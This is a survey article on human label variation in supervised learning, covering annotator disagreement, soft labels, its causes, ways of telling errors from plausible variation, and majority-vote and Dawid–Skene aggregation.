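# Human label variation: training and evaluating models on disaggregated annotations and soft labels

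## Annotators, labels and the assumption of one right answer

People who label the same comment, picture or sentence often disagree. Researchers call this disagreement human label variation when they treat it as possibly informative and not only as error. The topic is part of supervised machine learning, where a model learns a task from examples that people have labelled. For example, a company that wants to filter offensive comments collects comments, pays people, called annotators, to mark each one as offensive or not, and trains a model on the results. Each thing they label is an item, and one annotator's label for one item is an annotation. When annotators disagree about a comment, somebody has to decide what the model should learn from their labels and how to score its prediction for that comment.

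### Where labels come from

The simplest way to get labels is to have one expert label everything. *Learning from Disagreement*, a survey of the field by Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), points out that this works only for small and medium-sized datasets, and that any bias the expert has ends up in the data. Larger projects usually hire several experts, collect two or three annotations per item, and then adjudicate to settle on a single answer, the gold label. Experts are expensive, so many projects have turned to crowdsourcing, paying large numbers of people, mostly non-experts, small sums to label items online.

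Most projects end with one label per item. Those that use crowd workers usually assume that each item has a true label, that annotators report it with some noise, and that an aggregation method, most simply a majority vote, can recover it. Often an item has only one label to begin with. Aroyo and Welty (2015) wrote in *Truth Is a Lie* that in standard practice the vast majority of items, often more than 90 per cent, have only one annotator each, while all annotators label the small remainder so that the project can measure agreement.

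Assuming one right answer is practical, partly because accuracy becomes a simple count of matches. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, compare this to an exam with objective questions, which makes answers easy to collect and results easy to interpret. The assumption is also harmless for many questions. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts a single ground truth for "What is the capital of Italy?" but objects to it for "Is this comment toxic?"

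Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, worked out what the assumption commits a modeller to. What matters in the end is the model's average loss, its penalty for bad predictions, on items it has not seen. For an item x that average is

Σ_c p(c | x) · L(x, c)

where L(x, c) is the loss if the label turns out to be c, and p(c | x) is the probability that it does. Training on the most common label alone matches this sum only if p(c | x) is zero for every other label. That is a fair description of the capital of Italy. It fits photographs less well: Uma and colleagues reproduce a city scene whose gold label is "street" and which every one of its crowd annotators labelled "inside city".

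Despite criticism, the ground-truth assumption still leads people to treat disagreement as technical noise, according to a review by Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) of work published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) make the same complaint about preference data, the human judgments of which reply is better that developers use to tune language models. The major public preference datasets have either one annotator per example or one aggregated label. Yet in two preference datasets that researchers have checked, over 30 per cent of examples contain disagreement, and an analysis that Xu and colleagues cite attributes fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure annotation error.

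### One comment, three training targets

Annotators often disagree about whether a comment is offensive. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 10,753 tweets in which annotators split three to two on almost 30 per cent of the items, though its creators had picked tweets that seemed likely to divide people. For example, three annotators labelled a remark about Germans as tourists "offensive" and two labelled it "not offensive".

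With the classes in the order (offensive, not offensive), the five annotations yield these training targets:

| Target | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Majority label | the comment once, with (1, 0) |
| Soft label | the comment once, with (0.6, 0.4) |
| Disaggregated annotations | the comment five times, three times with "offensive" and twice with "not offensive" |

The majority label is a hard label, because it names one class and drops the rest. A soft label is the share of annotators who chose each class, used as a probability distribution. Disaggregated annotations are annotations kept separate, with or without a record of who gave each one. Entering an item once per annotation is called repeated labelling. A vote of five to nothing would have produced the same majority label as the vote of three to two, but a different soft label. A soft label does not record who voted which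 way, so a dataset that is meant to keep that information has to store the annotations together with the annotators' identities.

The goal is to know the judgment distribution, which is how everyone who might have judged the comment would have judged it. Five annotators give an estimate of (0.6, 0.4), and a sixth would move it to either (0.67, 0.33) or (0.5, 0.5).

### Predictions, entropy and agreement

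A classifier's predicted distribution gives each class a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the distribution for the comment is (0.7, 0.3). A user who needs a single answer takes the class with the higher probability, here "offensive".

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, measures how badly a predicted distribution q fits a target p:

H(p, q) = −Σ_c p(c) ln q(c)

The prediction (0.7, 0.3) has a loss of −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.70 against the soft label (0.6, 0.4). Its loss against the majority label is −ln 0.7 = 0.36, because only the first class counts. If the model instead predicts (0.99, 0.01), its loss against the majority label falls to 0.01, but its loss against the soft label rises to 1.85. The choice of target therefore determines whether training rewards or penalizes high confidence on this comment.

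When the prediction equals the target, cross-entropy reduces to entropy, H(p) = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c). For (0.6, 0.4) the entropy is 0.67, which is the lowest cross-entropy any prediction can reach against that soft label. A unanimous item has entropy 0, and an even split between two classes has 0.69. However, five annotators may agree on an item that a larger group would disagree on. Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 sentence pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed, and the average entropy was 0.31.

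Entropy describes a single item. For a whole dataset, projects usually report a coefficient of agreement that corrects for chance, since annotators who picked labels at random would still agree some of the time. A common choice is Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For plain categories, when every item has the same number of annotations, the observed disagreement D_o is the share of differing pairs among annotations of the same item. The expected disagreement D_e is the share of differing pairs among all annotations in the dataset, regardless of item. Adding a second comment that all five annotators find inoffensive to the example gives two comments with ten pairs of annotations each. Six of the first comment's pairs differ and none of the second's do, so D_o = 6/20 = 0.30. The ten annotations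 together form 45 pairs, of which 3 × 7 = 21 differ, so D_e = 21/45 = 0.47. Alpha is then 0.36, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. The annotators agreed in 70 per cent of pairs, compared with the 53 per cent expected by chance.

Krippendorff presents alpha as a guide to how far one can trust the data, which suits a task with one right answer. When items can be interpreted in more than one way, a low alpha may come from careless annotators or from ambiguous items. Xu and Jurgens (2026) object in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of work on annotator disagreement, that agreement coefficients don't distinguish between these causes. Nie and colleagues wanted contested items, so they had to check their workers some other way. They mixed in items on which more than 95 per cent of earlier annotators had agreed, and blocked anyone whose accuracy on those fell below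 75 per cent.

### The population or the person

"Learning from disagreement" can mean predicting how a population would divide over an item, or predicting what a particular person would say about it. The competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) made these separate tasks. For the first, a system had to output a distribution over the labels. For the second, it received an annotator's ID along with the item and had to output that annotator's label.

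A system that predicts (0.6, 0.4) for the five-annotator comment has done the first task perfectly, but its prediction doesn't show whether the fourth annotator was offended. A system that predicts all five labels can get the distribution by counting them, and some competitors in 2025 derived their distributions this way.

The gap between the goals is widest when the disagreement is between groups of annotators. In one dataset from the 2023 competition, three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people labelled 1,120 English tweets about immigration and Brexit for hate speech. Whenever the two groups split completely, the immigrants had marked the tweet as hate speech and the others had not. Knowing an annotator's group is therefore enough to predict their label on these tweets. The soft label leaves this out, because it is (0.5, 0.5), the highest entropy two classes allow, which makes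 the labels look random.

The right goal depends on the use. A newspaper that wants to know how its readers would take a comment needs a model that predicts the distribution of labels, while a filter that each reader can adjust needs one that predicts each person's label. Xu and Jurgens also identify models that predict a label for each group of annotators, which fall between the two.

### From ambiguous pronouns to shared tasks

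The idea that annotators may disagree without anyone being wrong predates most of the models it now concerns. In *The Reliability of Anaphoric Annotation, Reconsidered*, Poesio and Artstein (2005) had eighteen students at the University of Essex mark what the noun phrases in a dialogue about railway freight referred to. In a similar dialogue, a speaker mentions a boxcar with a bad wheel and adds that workers will start fixing "that" at midnight, which could mean the wheel or the boxcar. The students could mark more than one referent, and in the first half of their text at least one of them did so for 15 of 72 expressions. Poesio and Artstein argued that the annotation scheme may be fine and the text ambiguous, and they rejected as misguided the prevailing view that a better scheme would eliminate such disagreement.

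Ten years later Aroyo and Welty criticized the whole practice, listing seven "myths" of annotation, including that each item has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad and that detailed guidelines help. Their evidence came mostly from medical sentences. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, annotators agreed on how the two were related. They disagreed when a sentence said that antibiotics were scarce and DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. The researchers could therefore use disagreement to identify the vague sentence. In their experience, stricter guidelines removed disagreement only by forcing annotators to make choices they might not think valid. Aroyo and Welty also claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, a much stronger claim than these findings require. Even if the DDT sentence is vague, some labels for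 it could still be wrong.

They also found that the spread of labels settled down only at about 15 to 20 workers per sentence, many more than most datasets had. Two later datasets went well beyond that number and have become standard material for research on the subject:

- CIFAR-10H, by Peterson and colleagues, holds 511,400 human judgments of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Each image has about 51 judgments, and the low resolution helps to produce the variation that the researchers were after.
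- ChaosNLI, by Nie and colleagues, has 100 annotations for each of 4,645 items from natural language inference, the task of judging, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For two of its three parts they chose items on which the original five annotators had given the winning label only three votes, and with 100 votes the majority label changed for 25 per cent of the items in one part and 32 per cent in the other.

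In 2022, Plank proposed the term "human label variation" to bring together work that had gone under many names. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. The term covers plausible differences but excludes errors, such as slips of attention. It is impossible to tell from a three-to-two vote alone whether the two dissenters made an error or had a plausible different view, and Plank lists distinguishing the two among the open problems.

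By then researchers had begun to compete on such data in a series of shared tasks called Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), in which organisers release a dataset and rank teams on their predictions. *SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) combined five datasets of text and images and scored systems against both gold labels and, using cross-entropy, soft labels. More than 100 groups signed up but only one submitted to the final evaluation, perhaps because the organisers' baselines were hard to beat. The 2023 edition dropped the images, turned to subjective questions such as misogyny and abuse, and made cross-entropy the main score. Over 130 groups registered, and about 30 submitted predictions. In 2025 the organisers stopped scoring against a single correct label. They added ratings on a scale, such as sarcasm from 1 to 6, and the task of predicting individual annotators'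 labels, and they replaced cross-entropy with measures of distance between distributions. Fifteen teams took part.

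## Why annotators disagree

Annotators may disagree because an item is ambiguous, the classes are vague, their backgrounds and values differ, the task design led them to different labels, or one of them made a mistake. Two taxonomies suggest how common these causes are. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) classifies items from language inference, where annotators label a second sentence (the hypothesis) as "entailment" if it follows from the first (the premise), or else as "contradiction" or "neutral". *Why Don’t You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) classifies tweets on which one or two of five crowd workers disagreed with the majority about whether the text was offensive.

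| Task | Source of disagreement | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Language inference (389 items) | Uncertain sentence meaning | 267 (69%) |
| | Underspecified guidelines | 87 (22%) |
| | Annotator behaviour | 56 (14%) |
| Offensive tweets (2,574 items) | Subjectivity | 1,699 (66%) |
| | Ambiguity | 503 (20%) |
| | Missing information | 360 (14%) |
| | Slips | 12 (0.5%) |

An inference item can have several sources of disagreement, so the first three shares add up to more than 100 per cent. About 40 per cent of the tweets also had several sources, but Sandri and colleagues counted only the most likely one for each tweet.

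All these counts rest on experts' opinions about why other people disagreed, and the experts did not always agree with each other. Two linguists who categorized the same 200 tweets reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.59. For language inference, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69. Both measures correct for chance agreement.

### Ambiguity and missing context

In one inference item, a speaker complains that a place, possibly a stadium, is too small because about forty thousand people had to squeeze in. The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Three annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction. The speaker seems to think forty thousand isn't many, but it is a lot of people for one place, and nothing in the text defines "many."

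Annotators can disagree when a premise makes the hypothesis likely without stating it. In one example, a speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods. The annotators had to judge whether Sir James also thinks it absurd. Out of 100 annotators, 63 chose entailment and 35 chose neutral. Inferences of this kind were the most common cause of disagreement that Jiang and de Marneffe found.

Sandri and colleagues put the tweet "Who knew a side effect of COVID would be gross incompetence" under ambiguity, because readers have to recognize the sarcasm without hearing a tone of voice. They put "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:" under missing information, because it appears to introduce further tweets that the annotators could not see.

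Giving annotators more context may not reduce their disagreement. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 225 hypotheses about photographs. The same five annotators judged each hypothesis first against a caption and later against the photograph itself. Average entropy was 0.47 bits with the captions and 0.54 with the photographs, a difference small enough to be chance. (An even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 in the natural-logarithm formula.) Disagreement fell on 63 items but rose on 85. A photograph can settle what a caption leaves open, but it presumably also gives people more details to interpret. Some of the changes would probably have happened even if the annotators had read the same caption twice.

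The annotators also explained each label and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Their confidence averaged 5.39 on captions where they all agreed and 4.67 on captions where they split three to two, so most of these disagreements were between people who felt fairly sure.

### Vague and overlapping classes

Even a clear sentence can divide annotators if the class definitions don't cover it. In one premise, Nur Jahan, the wife of Jahangir, has something built for her father, who served as Mughal prime minister. The hypothesis is that her husband held that office. This is a contradiction if both sentences are about the same prime minister, but neutral if the two men could have served at different times. Of 100 annotators, 24 chose entailment, 45 neutral and 31 contradiction. The definitions are even less suited to pairs of questions. They don't specify what it would take for one question to contradict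 another, and annotators split 59 to 40 between neutral and contradiction on "Where is art?" and "What is the place of virtue?"

Jiang and de Marneffe conclude that the same soft label can mean different things. The annotators of the Sir James item may all have thought it fairly likely that Sir James agreed, in which case the 63 per cent is a rough measure of a shared belief. On the Nur Jahan item, each annotator may have been certain of their label under their own reading, in which case the percentages show how many annotators adopted each reading. They suggest checking this by letting annotators give several labels or move a slider, but did not do so themselves.

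Annotators can also disagree because classes overlap. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026) describes three annotators who labelled Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with up to three of eight emotions per sentence. In "Chew it well, he thought, and get all the juices", the old man is eating raw fish to keep up his strength. One annotator chose disgust, anger and anticipation. Another chose anger and anticipation and added "determination", which was not on the list. The two named the same main emotion 42 per cent of the time, but their agreement rose to 62 per cent when any shared emotion counted. Part of their apparent disagreement therefore came from having to pick one main emotion when several were present.

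### Background and values

The tweet "2nd wave about to be a bitch" divided annotators because some people find the swear word offensive and others hardly notice it. Sandri and colleagues classed this disagreement as subjectivity, along with disagreement over threats and over tweets on divisive topics, such as one that called Black Lives Matter a terrorist organization. But they inferred personal bias from the topic, without knowing the annotators' politics.

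Datasets that record who the annotators are provide better evidence, such as the tweets about immigration and Brexit on which Muslim immigrants and other annotators disagreed. But people with similar backgrounds can also disagree a great deal. The three Hemingway annotators were all women in their mid-twenties studying language technology or a related field. This is a reason to be cautious about models that use demographic details to predict a person's labels.

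### The design of the task

The same tweets can get different labels when a project changes how it asks for them. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 44,900 ratings that people gave to 3,000 tweets in five versions of a task on offensive language and hate speech. The share of tweets that people put in these classes varied between versions with a standard deviation of 2.7 to 3.3 percentage points, compared with at most 0.9 points from drawing a random sample of 3,000 tweets.

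The researchers also had seven language models label the tweets under 12 designs. They varied whether the model answered both questions at once, whether it received tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and whether it had to state its confidence. The standard deviation between designs was 5.6 to 5.7 points, and batching alone lowered the share of "offensive" labels by an average of 5.9 points. Repeating a design with the same model hardly changed the labels (the median kappa was 0.91, compared with 0.76 between designs). A team that uses only one design can therefore get consistent labels without noticing how much they depend on that design.

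These results concern the average label. They mean that a soft label partly reflects the annotation form, but they don't show that a bad form makes the annotators who use it disagree more with each other.

### Slips

One annotator marked the tweet "In a singular voice, art across the world.." as offensive, presumably by accident. Sandri and colleagues found only 12 slips like this, and in ten of them one annotator disagreed with the other four. The true number is probably higher, because the dataset's creators had already excluded low-quality workers and an outsider can recognize a slip only when the label is absurd.

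Inattention can also look like a difference of opinion. One of the Hemingway annotators assigned an emotion to only 184 of 1,677 sentences. If her blanks counted as "no emotion", her agreement with the other two was about 0.08 on the F1 score, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. On the sentences she did label, it was about 0.4, close to the 0.49 between the other two. She had left similar gaps in other research tasks, and Ohman and Koufakou treated the blanks as missing answers.

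### Asking more people

If disagreement were only random noise around a true answer, more annotators would make that answer clearer. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested this on 500 sentence pairs from five datasets. Fifty people rated each pair, using a slider to indicate how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. After unreliable workers were removed, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

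They reasoned that noisy ratings of a single true answer should form one bell curve around it, wider for harder items. For each pair they held out ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture that could have several peaks. They then compared how much probability each model assigned to the held-out ratings. For most pairs the mixture had no advantage, but where the models differed it was nearly always better, so its extra peaks were also present in the held-out ratings. Disagreement also persisted when the researchers varied how much context people saw. Plank cites the study as finding plausible variation in at least 20 per cent of its data.

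The test depends on noise following a bell curve. If ratings pile up at one end of a slider and trail off towards the other, a mixture may fit them better than a single curve, even if everyone has the same answer in mind. Errors can also persist in larger samples. If one person in ten misreads a sentence, about a tenth of annotators will misread it however many the researchers ask. Persistent disagreement is evidence against pure chance, but it doesn't show that the minority's reading is defensible.

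### Predicting disagreement from the wording

A linguist can usually find a reason why an item divided annotators, but the same reason may be present in items that cause little disagreement. For example, 82 of 100 annotators accepted the inference from "technological advances generally come in waves" to "advances in electronics come in waves", although electronics could be an exception. Predicting which items will divide annotators, without seeing the labels, is a harder test of an explanation.

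Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested whether words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only" help explain disagreement between annotators. These words change what follows from a sentence. For example, "some dogs bark" implies "some animals bark", but "no dogs bark" doesn't imply "no animals bark". Annotators who lose track of this might disagree with those who don't. Choi used a program to find such words in 3,113 ChaosNLI items and compared the results with the entropy of each item's 100 labels.

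Hypotheses with these words attracted somewhat more disagreement, but grouping hypotheses by them explained only 3 to 4 per cent of the variance in entropy. A model with 20 features of this kind explained 5 per cent on items it had not seen. The share of errors and the kinds of explanation that annotators gave were about the same with and without the words. One of the most divisive examples had none of them. Its premise says that tourist information offices can be very helpful, and its hypothesis is "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful". The votes were 25, 49 and 26.

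The estimate may be too low for language inference in general, because these ChaosNLI items were chosen for their low agreement. Richer features have done better in work on offensive language cited by Choi, where predictions correlated at roughly 0.3 to 0.45 with the variance of people's ratings. But Choi also cites a sentiment study in which the linguistic features of tweets had no meaningful association with agreement.

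### Telling errors from variation

Plank's definition of human label variation excludes errors, so applying it requires a way to find them. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) has annotators check their own and each other's explanations. Four annotators with training in computational linguistics first labelled 500 ChaosNLI items. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, the same four annotators saw all the explanations for each item, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgments.

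A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it confirmed their own explanation for it in the second round. Of the 878 distinct item-label pairs across the 500 items, 129 (15 per cent) were errors. The error rate was 25 per cent for contradiction, 20 per cent for entailment and 6 per cent for neutral. Removing the errors lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so much of the disagreement remained after annotators had checked their own work.

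Whether a label counts as an error can depend on who judges it. In one item, the premise says that the price of newspaper preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, but in the second round all four annotators rejected the explanation for that label. Another chose contradiction because the text says cents, not dollars. This annotator later rejected their own explanation, but two of the other three thought it made sense. The contradiction label is therefore an error if the annotator's own judgment decides, but valid if the majority of peers decides. Across the whole dataset, peers were stricter than annotators were about their own labels, and 27 per cent of labels would count as errors by the peers' judgment.

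The annotators' own verdicts can also be wrong. An annotator who misunderstood the task will probably confirm the mistake a month later. Another may give up a defensible reading after seeing three colleagues argue for a different one.

Counting votes is a poor substitute for this procedure. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank the 878 labels by how likely they were to be errors, then checked the top 100 in each ranking. A random ranking would have put about 15 errors in the top 100. Ranking by the 100 ChaosNLI votes put 35 there, and ranking by the four annotators' first-round votes put 42. The language model GPT-4, which had access to the explanations, reached 46, and the peers' judgments reached 47. Unpopular labels are more likely than others to be errors, but even in the best of these rankings, more than half of the top 100 labels were not errors.

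### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can also give annotators the same item again to see whether their answers change. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes comparing how well annotators agree with themselves and how well they agree with each other. If annotators keep giving the same answers but differ from one another, they probably have different views. If they contradict themselves, the item may be hard or ambiguous, or they may be making errors.

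*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) turns this into a formula for questions with two possible answers. D_diff is the probability that two different annotators give different answers, and D_same is the probability that one annotator gives different answers on two occasions. Then

D_diff − D_same = τ / 2

where τ stands for persistent disagreement. With the answers coded as +1 and −1, it is the variance between the annotators' average answers.

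Suppose that a comment's soft label is (0.6, 0.4), where 0.6 is the share of "offensive" answers. It could be that 60 per cent of people always call the comment offensive and 40 per cent never do. Two people chosen at random then disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, but nobody contradicts themselves. Or everyone could be undecided and say "offensive" 60 per cent of the time. Two people still disagree with probability 0.48, but so do two answers from the same person. The gap between the rates of disagreement across people and within a person is therefore 0.48 in the first case and zero in the second. One answer per person isn't enough to distinguish these cases, however many people answer.

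How often people contradict themselves depends on the task. The VariErr annotators failed to confirm 221 of their own 1,933 explanations (11 per cent), including at least one on 188 of the 500 items. Choi, who checked the program's output by hand, judged 60 sentences again after at least three days and agreed with the first round at a kappa of 0.93. That task had a fixed list of words to look for, which left little to interpretation. A short interval can also make people look more consistent than they are, because they may remember their first answer.

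### What annotators believe and how reliably they express it

An annotator can also be consistently mistaken. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, therefore separate what an annotator believes about an item from how reliably the annotator expresses that belief. They borrow the idea from survey research, which has long distinguished people's true answers from the ones they happen to give. In their model, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t is

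Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

The belief is μ_j + δ_ij, where μ_j is the interpretation that the population shares and δ_ij is the annotator's own lasting departure from it. The other terms affect how the belief turns into a label. They are the difficulty of the item (β_j), the annotator's general tendencies (ρ_i) and passing influences such as tiredness (σ_ijt). Chew and colleagues illustrate the terms with invented statements that two annotators judge twice:

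| Term | Statement | What the annotators do |
|---|---|---|
| δ_ij | "You're being ridiculous." | One says "offensive" both times and the other "not offensive" both times. Each stands by the answer. |
| β_j | "Oh, that's just perfect." | Both change their answer, because the meaning depends on a context they lack. |
| ρ_i | "Whatever you say, boss." | Both consider sarcasm offensive, but one of them misses it both times. |
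| σ_ijt | "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." | Neither considers it offensive, but one of them marks it so once. |

The first and third statements get the same labels, so asking annotators twice is not enough to distinguish a different belief from a lasting blind spot. The annotators also have to review their answers, as they did for VariErr. Statistical methods for cleaning crowd labels usually omit δ_ij. They assume each item has one hidden true label and therefore, as Xu and Jurgens point out, attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators.

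Chew and colleagues applied the model to VariErr using two definitions of error. When they defined errors as departures from the consensus label, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). When they defined errors as labels that the annotator later rejected, errors varied a lot between annotators (1.19) and hardly at all between items (0.05). The odds of a departure from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items, but annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on those items (odds ratio 0.68), so those who disagreed with the majority there seem mostly to have meant the labels they gave.

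The evidence is at best suggestive for the researchers' conclusion that individual beliefs describe this dataset better than a single truth. They used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items, so some of the ninefold difference results from that selection, and they measured variation between annotators in only four people. They also found that some annotators were especially likely to approve explanations written by particular other annotators, but the 16 pairings in this analysis include the four in which people judged their own explanations.

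Chew and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut rather than because they interpret the text the same way. Jiang and de Marneffe describe an example where, in the premise, something sounds convincing in the mouths of the white townsfolk of Salisbury, and in the hypothesis, the townsfolk think it sounds convincing. The premise doesn't specify who finds it convincing, but 68 of 100 annotators chose entailment, probably because the two sentences share most of their words.

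### The case for stricter guidelines

Whether disagreement is a sign of poor guidelines, as many people who run annotation projects believe, depends on whether the annotation is prescriptive or descriptive. Röttger and colleagues drew this distinction in 2022, and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applies it to hate speech. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply the one view set out in the guidelines, whatever they think themselves. Descriptive annotation encourages them to give their own views, so that the dataset captures the range of opinion.

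The case for prescription is strongest in content moderation, the example used in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*. A platform that deletes hateful posts should treat its users alike, which it can't do if the outcome depends on which annotator's values a model has learned. The annotators' job is therefore to apply a shared rule. If two of them disagree about a post, either one has misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap, and the project can fix both problems.

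Vague guidelines also make soft labels hard to interpret. Annotators who lack a rule make up their own, and the label distribution then combines answers to different questions. In the inference data, underspecified guidelines played a part in 22 per cent of the items that Jiang and de Marneffe categorized. A rule could also have settled most of the cases they attributed to annotator behaviour, for instance by specifying whether a hypothesis still follows if it adds a detail such as "said the report". Together these two groups account for 37 per cent of the items.

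*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) adds that even projects with detailed guidelines usually have no record of how annotators used them, because annotators enter a label but not the rule behind it. If annotators recorded both, a project's organizers could see whether two people had applied different rules or the same rule differently, and could then correct the guidelines without guessing at the cause.

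The main reply is that better guidelines would leave most of the disagreement in place or only hide it. In the other 63 per cent of the inference items, the disagreement came from the meaning of the sentences alone. A rule that forty thousand people count as "many" could make annotators agree, but readers outside the project would still interpret the sentence differently.

For some purposes, researchers want to know how people react without training. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount an early debate about this in language inference, in which Zaenen and colleagues asked in 2005 for a more precise definition of the task and Manning replied in 2006 that it should stay natural for untrained people. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski sided with Manning and kept their own instructions short because they wanted to know which inferences people make without guidance. Similarly, a rule that swear words are never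 offensive would make annotators agree on the "2nd wave" tweet, but a newspaper could not learn from their labels which readers the tweet would offend.

Dataset creators have to decide whether their dataset is prescriptive or descriptive before they can interpret annotators' votes, because disagreement is a fault in a prescriptive dataset but a finding in a descriptive one.

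## Majority labels and what aggregation removes

Aggregating annotations into one label is a sensible way to remove mistakes when each item has a right answer, as in a prescriptive dataset. In a descriptive dataset, the same aggregation also removes differences of opinion among annotators.

### The case for voting

Suppose that a comment has a true label and that five annotators each find it with probability 0.7, independently of one another. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

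P(majority right) = 10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.84

The factors 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways in which exactly three and exactly four of the five annotators can be right. A majority vote of five mediocre annotators is as accurate as one annotator who is right 84 per cent of the time, and a vote of fifteen would reach 95 per cent. But voting helps only if annotators do better than chance. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority of five is right only 32 per cent.

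Majority voting also ignores how common each class is. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) studied two-class tasks in which all annotators have the same error rate on both classes. They proved that majority voting matches the best possible rule only if each class's share of the items lies between the error rate and one minus the error rate. If annotators are wrong 30 per cent of the time, each class must make up 30 to 70 per cent of the data. If only 10 per cent of comments are offensive, a comment that these annotators vote three to two to call offensive has only a 21 per cent chance of being so, because most of these splits come from mistakes on the many inoffensive comments. The best rule would therefore require at least four of the five votes to label a comment offensive.

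### Weighting the annotators

A simple vote gives careless annotators as much influence as careful ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing any of the true answers. Their method alternates between guessing the labels and grading the annotators:

1. Guess each item's label from the votes.
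2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each annotator gives each label to items of each class. This yields a table of error rates for every annotator, and the share of items in each class.
3. Use these numbers to recompute how probable each class is for each item, so that votes from accurate annotators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 is an application of Bayes' rule. If π_k is the share of items in class k, and θ_j(k, l) is the probability that annotator j gives label l to an item of class k, then the probability that item i belongs to class k is proportional to

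π_k · Π_j θ_j(k, y_ij)

where y_ij is the label that annotator j gave the item. Suppose that three annotators call a comment offensive and two don't, and that the classes are equally common. If the three are right 60 per cent of the time and the two 90 per cent, the odds that the comment is offensive are (0.6/0.4)³ · (0.1/0.9)² = 0.042. The method concludes, with 96 per cent confidence, that the two dissenters are right.

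Because Dawid and Skene's method gives each annotator a separate error rate for each class, it can also handle annotators who err in different directions. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) applied it to five dentists who looked for tooth decay in X-rays. Four of them rarely mistook a healthy tooth for a decayed one but often missed decay. The fifth was better at recognizing decay than healthy teeth, and for 789 teeth was the only one to report decay. The method therefore gives little weight to this dentist's "decayed" labels and a lot to their "healthy" labels.

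Aggregation models such as Dawid and Skene's often give only a modest gain over majority voting. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) notes that majority voting is often a strong baseline. In a test with simulated annotators, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that labels from Dawid and Skene's model improved one type of classifier by 1.2 to 1.8 F1 points over majority labels, while the difference for another type was less than one point.

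If there is a true label, the share of votes is a poor estimate of its probability. With five annotators who are each right 70 per cent of the time and two equally common classes, the winning label in a three-to-two vote is right with probability 0.70, though its vote share is only 0.6. In a four-to-one vote, the probability is 0.93 and the vote share is 0.8. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) found that vote shares were also underconfident by this standard in 39 datasets labelled by people, while Dawid and Skene's probabilities were overconfident. The overconfidence probably arises in part because the method treats errors as independent, so if one misleading phrase fools five people, it counts their votes as five separate pieces of evidence.

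### How a minority disappears

Majority voting removes minority opinions for the same reason it removes errors. Suppose a fifth of all annotators consistently find a certain kind of remark offensive, and the rest consistently don't. If a project picks five annotators at random for each remark of this kind, the majority label is "offensive" only when at least three of them belong to the minority, which happens 5.8 per cent of the time. With fifteen annotators, a majority label of "offensive" occurs 0.4 per cent of the time. The labels used to train a model would therefore contain almost no trace of an opinion that one annotator in five holds, and collecting more annotations per remark would make it rarer still. Soft labels would average 20 per cent "offensive" with either number of annotators.

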